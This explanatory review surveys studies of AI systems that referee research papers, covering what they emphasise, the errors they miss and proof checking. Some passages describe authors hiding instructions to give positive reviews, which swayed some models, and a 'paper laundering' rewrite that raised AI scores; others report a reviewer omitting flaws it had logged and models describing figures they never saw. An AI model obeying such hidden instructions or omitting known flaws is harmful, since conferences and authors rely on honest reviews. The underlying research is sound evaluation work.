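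The survey was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about AI reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review, compared with 22,977 papers. Authors also supplied 65 per cent of the ratings of human reviews but 29 per cent of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate more harshly than committee members, this would lower the average for human reviews more than the average for AI reviews. The table could therefore overstate the AI reviews' advantages, although both groups tended to prefer the AI reviews.

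Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written. Human reviews came with a score that could lead to the paper's rejection and AI reviews didn't, so a disappointed author had less reason to resent the AI review. The survey is good evidence that many people at the conference found the AI reviews useful, with 53.9 per cent saying so and 20.2 per cent disagreeing, but it is weaker evidence about which reviews were better.

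### Fewer complaints about writing, more about missing code

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. They studied emphasis more directly by sorting the weaknesses that models and people had listed into novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility and "others".

Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did. The share was 15.0 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and 20.4 points lower for GPT-5-mini. Several models devoted a larger share than humans did to reproducibility, meaning whether the paper gives other researchers what they need to repeat the work. The share was 13.1 points higher for GPT-4.1-mini and 11.2 points higher for Llama 3.3 70B.

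Li and colleagues' definition of clarity includes logical flow and the discussion of related work, so some comments about clarity may be substantive. But the narrower category of writing quality shows the same pattern. All 12 models criticised it less than people did, by 5.3 to 11.8 points.

On school essays, models asked for mechanical fixes more often than teachers did, but on research papers, human reviewers comment more on the writing than AI reviewers do. This contradicts the idea that AI reviewers focus on surface problems because they can't do anything else. School essays probably contain more mechanical errors than conference papers, but the instructions also differed, since the models that read the essays could comment on anything.

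In their prompt, Li and colleagues listed the categories with their subheadings, such as "Soundness of theoretical claims", and told the models to label every weakness with one of the categories. They also asked for only three to five key weaknesses, whereas the human reviewers had filled in the conferences' own forms. A reviewer who can list only five weaknesses is unlikely to include typos, so this limit alone could account for part of the gap in clarity.

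Differences between the versions of the papers used may explain more of it. Shin and colleagues used only rejected papers because OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, provides the final version of accepted ones. Li and colleagues included many accepted papers. If their models read the final versions, those papers' authors may already have rewritten the passages that human reviewers found unclear.

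A comment about reproducibility doesn't have to be deep either. The share of GPT-4.1-mini's criticism that concerned missing code or data was 16.2 percentage points above the human share, while the share that concerned whether the evaluation was appropriate was 14.5 points below. A reviewer can see that a paper has no link to its code without understanding the experiment, but judging the evaluation requires knowing what the method is supposed to do and which rival methods it should beat. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, however, mentioned missing code about as often as people did.

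Missing code is a substantive matter, because other researchers may need it to check the result, but in many papers it is a minor fault that the authors can fix by uploading a file. The same goes for a missing setting or a request for one more dataset. A review could therefore avoid surface comments entirely and still deserve the complaint about nitpicking that AAAI-26 respondents made. Length adds to the problem, since the models' reviews averaged between 194 and 516 words, compared with 155 for human reviews.

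### Praise for novelty, but little doubt

A paper can be sound and clearly written and still add nothing to what researchers already know. The models in *Mind the Blind Spots* rarely gave this problem as much attention as experts did. An earlier version of that paper, *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), shows that the models did mention novelty, but to praise papers for it.

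The researchers took more than 670 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024 and extracted the main strengths and weaknesses of each from a senior reviewer's summary justifying the decision. They then asked eight models to review the papers under four headings (summary, strengths, weaknesses and final judgement). Because the researchers didn't suggest topics, the study is a better test of what models bring up unprompted than one that supplies the categories.

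The study measured agreement between models and experts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. On novelty as a strength, DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 405B all scored 0.66. On novelty as a weakness, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini scored 0.12 and Llama scored 0.01. All three scored 0.95 on validity as a weakness, but a model gets credit if it and the experts both raise some problem of validity, even if the problems are entirely different.

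The models' reviews were also more favourable than the experts'. The models listed roughly as many strengths as weaknesses, while the experts' summaries contained about twice as many weaknesses as strengths. ICLR had rejected every paper in the test, but GPT-4o, the strictest model, recommended rejecting only 28 per cent, and o1 only 3 per cent.

A likely reason for the lopsided treatment of novelty is that authors explain in the introduction what is new about their work, and a model can repeat this as a strength. Objecting requires knowledge of earlier work that the authors left out or played down. The praise in Li and colleagues' study fits this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B devoted 21.2 points more of its praise to the originality of the problem than human reviewers did, and 15.8 points less to the originality of the method. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, but the Gemini models didn't.

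Systems built specifically for reviewing vary more. For PRISM, Phan and colleagues examined what five such systems and human reviewers wrote about the novelty of 1,000 machine learning papers. The human reviewers called the work novel in 59 per cent of their remarks on novelty. Two of the systems, SEA and DeepReview, did so in 79 per cent and 39 per cent of theirs. DeepReview called the work not novel in another 33 per cent. So not all AI reviewers are reluctant to question novelty.

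It is harder to tell whether DeepReview's doubts were justified. Phan and colleagues checked each remark against abstracts of earlier papers and scored how well the abstracts supported it. SEA, the most agreeable system, scored highest at 0.833, compared with 0.787 for human reviewers and 0.759 for DeepReview. But the score covers only the remarks a reviewer made, so SEA could score well by making safe remarks without ever mentioning an earlier paper that undermines the paper's claim.

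Access to earlier work isn't enough for an AI reviewer to judge a paper's novelty well. The AAAI-26 system could search the web for related papers, but its weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact was still the most frequent complaint in the written comments.

### Does the criticism fit the paper?

A weak paper should attract more criticism than a good one. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, a different team from the one that tested 12 models, checked whether it does. They sorted 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS into good, borderline and weak according to the human reviewers' scores, and had five models review them. Software then counted the scientific terms in each part of a review, such as the names of methods, tasks and measures. These are the average counts per review for ICLR 2025:

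| Part of the review | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers | Change from good to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 | +50% |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +5.7% |
| Strengths, human | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 | −42.5% |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 | +4% |

GPT-4o criticised worse papers barely more than better ones, and praised them no less. The same was true of the other models and conference years.

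The measure has two problems. It counts terms rather than flaws, so one sentence about an error in the main proof might add only one or two to the total, while a list of extra datasets to try would add several. The human trend also partly reflects how the papers were grouped. The reviewers whose scores placed a paper in the "weak" group also wrote the long lists of weaknesses, and they may have written more to justify a low score. Neither problem explains why GPT-4o wrote as much praise for weak papers as for good ones.

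GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones are much harsher. In the 12-model study, GPT-5.4 rated ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points below the human average on a ten-point scale, while Llama 3.3 70B rated them 1.81 points above it. But a lower average doesn't show that a model is better at telling good papers from weak ones, since a reviewer could lower every score by the same amount.

Newer models also tend to ask the same questions of different papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had GPT and Claude models review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews each appeared for fewer than 1 per cent. This comparison favours people, because many reviewers with different habits wrote the human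 reviews. A question with a stock opening can be a good one, but a question such as "how sensitive is the method" to some setting fits almost any machine learning paper, much as a model's request for more detail fits almost any student essay.

PRISM provides only weak evidence on whether reviews put serious flaws first, because its lenient measure gave people and all five AI systems nearly the same high score. The review forms may also have raised the scores. The measure follows the order of the text, and a conference review usually puts the weaknesses section before the questions section, where smaller points tend to appear.

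The proportions of critical and minor flaws that each reviewer reported are more informative. Phan and colleagues had a small Gemini model judge which of the flaws raised by human and AI reviewers were valid and which were critical, and they pooled the valid ones. They also recorded how reviewers divided their arguments among novelty, methodology, experiments and clarity.

| Reviewer | Critical flaws reported | Minor flaws reported | Share of arguments about clarity |
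|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34.3% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| Reviewer2 | 59.1% | 45.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepReview | 33.2% | 22.8% | 8.1% |
| CycleReviewer | 24.0% | 18.6% | 12.3% |
| SEA | 22.2% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| TreeReview | 27.2% | 33.2% | 24.0% |

TreeReview comes closest to the reviewer people worry about, one that attends to polish more than substance. It devoted twice as much of its argument to clarity as human reviewers did, and reported a larger share of the minor flaws than of the critical ones. Only a third of its statements gave evidence for a judgement, compared with 57 per cent of the human reviewers' statements. Reviewer2, DeepReview and CycleReviewer, like human reviewers, reported a larger share of the critical flaws than of the minor ones. Reviewer2's lead should be treated with some caution because the pool of flaws used for scoring includes every valid flaw a reviewer raises, which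 tends to favour reviewers that raise many.

Phan and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers dwell on surface issues because of how the reviewing systems work, not because of an inherent defect in language models. The differences between the five systems support this but don't isolate the cause, because the systems differ in their underlying models as well as their procedures. Three use models trained specifically for reviewing, while TreeReview and Reviewer2 rely on prompts.

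### When better prose earns a better score

A paper's writing can influence an AI reviewer's judgement even when the review says little about it. In a second experiment on the same 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each paper using its source file and an AI review of it. The model ran no new experiments, and nobody checked its changes. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents a paper.

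The team tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. The rewritten papers used both cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", more often than the originals.

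The result resembles the halo effect that Braddock's team noticed in the marking of essays. But the experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse than people in this respect, because no human reviewers scored the rewritten papers. Some of the gain may be deserved if the rewritten papers were easier to follow.

Some rewrites also changed the content, adding interpretations of the results that the experiments didn't support. A careful reviewer should have lowered the score for these, so they don't justify the higher scores, but they do mean that the increase can't be attributed to style alone. The rewriter had also seen a review of the paper and could address its criticisms by changing the text, for example by adding a caveat. One of the four prompts even told the rewriter to try to manipulate the reviewer.

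Authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Most conferences forbid this, but authors may use AI to improve their writing, which makes rewriting harder to police. A model that resists hidden instructions can still give higher scores to rewritten papers. When Li, Xiong and colleagues hid an instruction to give only a positive review, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for about three-quarters of the papers it had originally scored below 8, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 9.5 per cent. But in the rewriting experiment, every reviewer, including GPT-5.4, raised more scores than it lowered.

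Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They argue that an automated reviewer must at least resist this kind of manipulation and preserve the variety of views that several people bring. They found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.81. The score reflects wording as well as content, so it doesn't measure how many distinct flaws a group of AI reviewers would find. But the higher similarity is a reason to doubt that a second or third AI review adds as much as another human one.

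Human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, but Baumann and colleagues argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a journal or conference combines their reviews. AI reviewers are more likely to share a weakness, and one rewriting method raised scores from all three models.

Biswas and colleagues conclude more favourably from AAAI-26 that current AI methods "can already make meaningful contributions to scientific peer review", but they disagree with Baumann and colleagues less than this suggests. The AAAI-26 reviews replaced no human reviewer and gave no scores, so authors could not raise an AI score by rewriting their papers. Biswas and colleagues also describe AI and human reviews as complementary, a finding that Baumann and colleagues cite in support of their own position. The survey supports offering authors and reviewers an extra set of comments,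 but not using an AI system's score to help decide which papers to accept, which the rewriting experiment gives good reason to avoid.

Baumann and colleagues want more rigorous tests before conferences go further with AI reviewing, and point to one at NeurIPS 2026. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them, whereas the AAAI-26 respondents always knew the source of each review.

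## Do AI referees detect errors that undermine a paper?

AI models asked for a referee report without being told what to look for usually miss most of the errors that researchers have planted in the paper. In a 2026 comparison of twelve systems, the best model found 60 to 80 per cent, and the others improved a great deal when told which kinds of error to check for. But many of these errors were obvious mistakes that would do a paper little harm, and AI reviewers do worse when a paper claims more than its evidence supports.

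### Breaking a sound paper's logic

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions. They found that this had no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems wrote.

The experiment is *counterfactual*, meaning that it compares a review of a paper with a review of the same paper after one thing has changed. It has six steps:

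1. The researchers took 133 empirical papers that leading AI and language-processing conferences had accepted, assuming that the reasoning in them was sound.
2. GPT-4o-mini listed each paper's findings, the conclusions that support each finding and the results that support each conclusion.
3. The model then made up to three faulty copies of each paper, breaking a different link in each. It distorted a finding (for example, by turning a correlation into a cause), added an invented result to a conclusion, or weakened a result while keeping the conclusion drawn from it. This produced 391 faulty copies.
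4. The researchers also made 540 harmless copies. In these they switched between American and British spelling or between active and passive sentences, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions.
5. Each AI reviewer reviewed the originals and the copies.
6. For each copy, the researchers measured how far the review differed from the review of the original in its number of comments on soundness, its share of positive statements and its overall score. The effect of faulty logic is the average change for faulty copies minus the average change for harmless ones.

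One original paper reported that a speech model outperformed text-only models and earlier speech models. In the faulty copy, the model "outperforms all existing models". In the faulty copy of another paper, a consistency score in a table is 0.807 instead of 0.907. None of the AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the faulty copies than to the harmless ones on any of the three measures.

Dycke and Gurevych simulated a good reviewer to check that the measures could detect one. They paraphrased an AI review of the original paper, added a comment on the planted fault and lowered the score. All three measures showed a significant effect.

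That check is easier than the real test because the simulated reviewer repeats its first review almost entirely, while a real AI reviewer writes a new one each time. When AI systems reviewed an original paper and its harmless copy, only 27 to 57 per cent of all the points appeared in both reviews, depending on the system. With that much variation, one extra comment about a planted fault could easily be hard to detect. Some of the edits may also not deserve a lower score. Three language researchers judged that 90 per cent of a sample of edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with one another only weakly.

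In the experiment, broken logic didn't reliably change the overall verdict, so a conference that relied on these systems' scores would have treated the faulty papers much like the sound ones. The experiment doesn't show how often the reviews mentioned the fault.

### Noticed but left out

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, provides that figure. It used 115 papers from the same collection, each with one planted error, and counted an error as detected if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses.

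| Review system | Model | Distorted findings | Altered results | Unsupported conclusions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5 397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5 397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3 8B | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3 8B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

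AI reviewers sometimes report broken logic, but the best system in this test missed nearly three-quarters of the errors. That system, ProReviewer, was the team's own and used a much smaller model than its closest rivals.

ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of its claims, marking each as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. If the review omits an error, the log therefore shows whether the system missed it or recorded it and left it out.

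Fang and colleagues examined the logs for 150 missed errors, 50 of each type. For 44 per cent of the missed conclusion errors, the inconsistency appeared in the log. In one case, ProReviewer had marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the only problems listed in its review were missing comparisons and too few ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes).

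If that sample is typical, ProReviewer detected about 59 per cent of the unsupported conclusions but told the author about fewer than half of those. It reported 27 per cent of all the unsupported conclusions. It also detected 44 per cent of the remaining 73 per cent, or another 32 per cent of the total, but left them out of its reviews. The researchers had trained the system to write technically detailed reviews that refer to specific parts of the paper and to match human scores. They had not rewarded it for choosing the most serious entries in its log.

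With the other two types of error, ProReviewer mostly failed at an earlier stage. In about half of the result errors it missed, it accepted a claim in the text without checking it against the altered number. Among the distorted findings, reversals of cause and effect were the hardest to catch. Both directions can look plausible, and a reviewer has to think through the experiment's design to tell which one the experiment supports.

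### Asking for errors instead of a review

For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues asked the models only to point to suspect passages, which should be easier than writing a full review. Each of the benchmark's 713 planted errors invalidates one of its paper's key claims. GPT-5 did best, finding the error in 39.1 per cent of papers when it could name ten passages and in 19.2 per cent when only the first three counted. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the error in 21.5 per cent of papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8 per cent.

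GPT-5 did better still in a benchmark with more errors in each paper. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had several models insert errors into 220 papers selected for oral presentation at major AI conferences. More than ten usable errors per paper remained after filtering. On a subset of the papers, GPT-5 found 51.4 per cent of the errors in a single reading and 62 per cent when it reviewed each section separately, using notes on the whole paper.

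Tu and colleagues found that models were generally better at detecting explicit inconsistencies, logical flaws and missing disclosures than exaggerated claims. Exaggeration can be serious, since readers may act on a conclusion that the results don't support. Human referees are also poor at spotting it, as Baxt's team found with their invented migraine trial.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (Alharbi, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and checked that the paper still contained evidence contradicting each one. Two models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers, claims and figures raised this to 22.2 per cent.

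With the ordinary instructions, neither model ever noticed a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show that it rises. Giving the models the figures made them find fewer errors and award higher scores. When Alharbi withheld the figures, half of the reviews described them anyway.

The models' scores would not have helped an editor either. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the two models read only the text, their average scores for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2.

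### From a typo to a contradiction

Zubeldia and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which errors AI reviewers report. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all too recent to have been in the training data of the models they tested. An AI model made three faulty copies of each paper, each with up to four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues". Each type of error appeared at a different level of severity in each of the three copies. This gave 357 errors rather than 360, because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

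The twelve systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the coding agent Claude Code, each with two prompts, plus three publicly available reviewing systems and the researchers' own system, Skepthical. The table shows average detection rates, leaving out two systems that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General issues | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
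| General issues | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |

The general issues are most relevant to whether AI reviewers attend to polish at the expense of substance. The subtle ones are surface faults, such as "affect" in place of "effect" or a symbol that changes from a small *f* to a capital *F*. The clear ones include contradictions between a paper's methods and its results, and references to the wrong figure or to evidence that the paper never presents. In one paper, the model changed "the duration of the expanding phase" to "the duration of the contracting phase", contradicting the surrounding text.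 The blatant ones include abstracts that contradict the body, such as one altered to say that the cost of a method grows steeply when the paper showed that it grows only mildly.

The AI reviewers reported typos and similar slips more often than clear errors, by 13 percentage points in astrophysics and 26 in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to the slips being easier to spot. A reviewer can catch a misused "affect" by reading one sentence, but has to compare two passages to catch a contradiction. An abstract that contradicts the whole paper is easier to notice than a contradiction between two passages, because the topic comes up repeatedly.

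This is fairly direct evidence that AI reviewers can report a trivial fault and miss a more important one, but each figure for general issues is based on just 15 errors, and the researchers didn't test whether the drop from subtle to clear was statistically significant. Some of the clear errors are also quite harmless. A reference to the wrong figure is quick to fix, and an invented remark about "preliminary checks" may not affect any conclusion. The benchmark also doesn't account for the order of comments, so it doesn't measure whether a review that reported both a typo and a contradiction put the contradiction first.

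### The model and the instructions

The prompts differed greatly in length. The shorter one asked in a single sentence for a referee report, while the longer one ran to 5,946 words of detailed instructions taken from Skepthical. In an additional test, the researchers used a 471-word prompt that listed the four types of error with a brief example of each. These are the shares of all planted errors that each reviewer found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second:

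| Reviewer | One sentence | Short list | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% / 64% | 69% / 76% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% / 44% | 53% / 66% | 53% / 72% |
| Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 | 29% / 34% | 53% / 67% | 61% / 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% / 11% | 21% / 49% | 37% / 51% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. Someone who finds that one model misses obvious errors therefore can't conclude much about AI reviewers in general.

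The short list gave most of the benefit of the long instructions, and an author needs only a few minutes to write a list of things to check. But the list named exactly the four types of error that the researchers had planted. An author who doesn't know what is wrong with a paper can't write a list that matches its errors so well, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

Claude Code can run programs and download papers, but with the one-sentence prompt it found fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the long instructions, it found more of the numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics, where it could check them by calculation.

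Citation errors were the hardest for most systems because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to detect them. Claude Code could have done so but never did, even when given the long instructions. Skepthical retrieves cited papers automatically and found 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 27 per cent for the other systems in the main comparison. It had no such advantage in machine learning. The models seem to be more accurate about that field's literature, and a well-read person could spot more of the planted errors there from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

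Overall, Skepthical found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 77 per cent in machine learning. Neither figure differs significantly from GPT-5.5's with the short list, although Skepthical makes many more model calls and uses models from three companies. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public service, found 41 per cent in astrophysics, the only field in which the researchers tested it.

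The two systems that found almost nothing were small models trained specifically for reviewing. One, a detector that Tu and colleagues had trained on their own planted errors, found less than 3 per cent of the errors in each field. Its training evidently didn't carry over to a different set of planted errors.

Different systems also missed different errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80 per cent of the numerical errors and Claude Code with the long instructions found 91 per cent. Whether one found an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If their misses were fully independent, the two together would find about 98 per cent (1 − 0.20 × 0.09). So although Baumann's team found that AI reviews of the same paper closely resemble each other, this may not hold for systems that check a paper in different ways.

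No human referees took part in the comparison. The medical referees in the earlier trials were looking for weaknesses in a study's methods, so their detection rates aren't comparable with these.

### The price in false alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on copies without planted errors and had AI judges assess the problems it reported. In astrophysics, the judges rated fewer than 9 per cent of these reports as clearly false for every system except the two small models. In machine learning, the three models with the long instructions had higher rates, from 11.5 to 22.7 per cent.

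The short list was less beneficial by this measure. In astrophysics, it raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 61 to 69 per cent, but also its false-positive rate from 9 to 17 per cent. Gemini's false-positive rate rose from 7 to 27 per cent.

Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30 per cent of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning, compared with 3 per cent of general issues.

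These rates are less certain than the detection rates. The judges rarely disagreed about whether a review mentioned a planted error, because they had a description of the error to check against. On one paper, a human annotator agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. The judges of false positives agreed much less about general issues, and no person checked their decisions.

Penalising false alarms can change which model scores best. For *SciReview*, experts planted plausible conceptual errors in research texts, leaving out any that a reviewer could catch by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4 found 62 per cent of the errors on average, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. When a single false positive cancelled all credit for an attempt, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10 per cent, while Gemini scored 45 per cent. Experts also rated Gemini's reviews the highest for overall quality.

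*SciReview* suggests that models with high detection rates may be matching surface patterns rather than working through the science, but the drop from 62 to 10 per cent doesn't establish this. A reviewer who worked through every step but reported every doubt would also do badly under the stricter rule, since one mistaken doubt would cancel several correct findings. The rule suits a reader who will act on a report without checking it, but an author who can dismiss a wrong comment in a minute may reasonably prefer the model that finds more errors.

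### Errors that authors really made

Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make, so some researchers have tested models on papers with known mistakes. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers whose authors had withdrawn them from the preprint site arXiv. Of the reasoning models they tried, all available in May or June 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best at identifying the problem.

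Dycke and Gurevych cite a detection rate of around 40 per cent from this work, which seems to contradict their own result. Their explanation is that many of the errors test a model's memory. A model can recognise a misprinted standard formula, for example, without following the paper's argument. In their own experiment, a reviewer had to compare a paper's claims with its results.

Vague withdrawal notes may also explain part of the difference. When the notes are vague, the detection rate depends on how strictly researchers match comments to them, as it did for Teo's team. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* avoids this problem by using 91 errors in published papers that authors and annotators confirmed.

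Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers to look for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83 per cent). Most were fairly minor, though some could have affected the papers' results. The study shows that a model can find real mistakes that human referees had let through, but not what share of the mistakes it finds, because nobody knows how many the papers contain.

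### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how well the planted errors are hidden. In PaperAudit-Bench, the same detectors found 62 per cent of the errors that GPT-5 wrote but only 43 per cent of those that Grok 4 wrote. Detection rates on two benchmarks could therefore differ by almost 20 percentage points even if the reviewers were equally good. This also complicates the comparison between fields in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro the machine learning ones.

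The studies also set different standards for success. Dycke and Gurevych checked whether the review as a whole changed, Fang and colleagues whether it mentioned the error among the weaknesses, and Xi and colleagues whether it identified the passage containing the error. A reviewer could meet the second standard but fail the other two by mentioning an overstated conclusion in one line of a favourable review without saying where it occurs.

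The age of the models also matters. Dycke and Gurevych tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and other models that were already old when the journal version of their paper came out in 2026. The same is true of the two models in Alharbi's audit. Xi and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often found no errors, with Sonnet 4.5, which did better.

But newer models can still miss most errors. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11 to 12 per cent of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, about the same share that Alharbi's much older models found in a different set of errors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the test's three main models, so its detection rates may understate what the best current systems can find.

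## Can AI reviewers find the flaw that breaks a proof?

AI reviewers can find many of the errors that break real proofs, and in one test a Google tool found 26 out of 29. They also flag correct steps as errors, and Google hasn't published how often its tool does this.

Proofs strain the distinction between small faults and serious ones, because later lines depend on earlier ones. An essay can survive a bad paragraph, but one false step can leave a proof's conclusion with no support at all. Here is a well-known false proof, with a slip in notation added to the last line:

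> **Claim.** In any group of *n* horses, all the horses are the same colour.
>
> 1. A single horse is the same colour as itself, so the claim is true when *n* = 1.
> 2. Suppose the claim is true for every group of *k* horses, and take a group of *k* + 1.
> 3. Leave out the last horse. The remaining *k* horses are all the same colour.
> 4. Put it back and leave out the first horse. Again, the remaining *k* horses are all the same colour.
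> 5. The horses in the middle are in both groups, so all *n* + 1 horses are the same colour.

One reviewer writes, "In line 5, *n* + 1 should be *k* + 1." Another writes, "With two horses there is no middle, so line 5 doesn't follow." Both are right, but correcting the letter only tidies the proof of a false claim. With two horses, leaving out the last and then the first gives two groups of one horse each. The groups have no horse in common, so line 5 can't show that the two horses are the same colour.

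The step works for every group of more than two horses. If every two horses had the same colour, every three would too, and so on. A reviewer who tried line 5 with ten horses would therefore find nothing wrong with it. The fault is confined to one case of one line, but nobody can repair it, because two horses can have different colours.

A false step in a proof doesn't always invalidate the main result. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later reported errors. One author wrote that a lemma contained a miscalculation but the main results were unchanged. Another wrote that a faulty lemma "affects the main result, and we do not know whether it is true". To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to work out what else in the paper depends on the lemma.

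### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A third reviewer might write, "Horses come in different colours, so this proof must be wrong." That is true, but it doesn't help the author find the mistake. In research, nobody may know in advance whether the theorem is true, so the reviewer has to find the faulty step.

*FaithSieve* (2026) scores AI checkers in two ways. Binary accuracy measures whether they can tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy also requires them to identify the first step that makes a proof unreliable. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of AI-written solutions to competition problems, also scores the verdict on each step. Judging the whole proof is easier because a checker can get credit for rejecting a bad proof even if it objects to a sound line.

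AI reviewers can also miss the main flaw in real papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. One was a mathematics paper withdrawn because of a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. An expert read the objections that OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised to this paper. Both models objected only to Section 3, the one part that the gap didn't affect. o3 rejected a correct formula there, possibly because the paper presents it differently from most sources on the internet.

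Barkallah and colleagues try to make the faulty step easier to find by having a model rewrite the proof as separate blocks. Each block states what it assumes, what it concludes and how it gets there. The model then checks the blocks one at a time, and a further pass filters out objections that aren't serious enough to report by the user's standard. For example, a typo might matter to someone about to publish but not to someone who only wants to know whether the proof works.

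In one competition solution, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten version placed the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the checker caught the mistake.

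Stricter checking can also reject valid proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. An agent that checked every step failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.

### What extra computation buys

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses more computation on the harder parts of a paper. A model that reviews a long paper in a single call may run out of space for its reasoning before it has checked every proof. Running it repeatedly makes it more likely to find a critical error, but also produces more false alarms. If each run produces ten objections and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a critical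 error, ten runs will produce about a hundred objections, of which, on average, one will identify a critical error.

The Paper Assistant Tool works in four stages:

1. One agent divides the paper into sections by theme, which may overlap.
2. It gives each section a share of the computation according to how dense and complex the material is.
3. Review agents check the sections in depth, each with the whole paper available for reference.
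4. A final agent removes duplicates, uses Google Search to check for invented papers or theorems, and writes the review.

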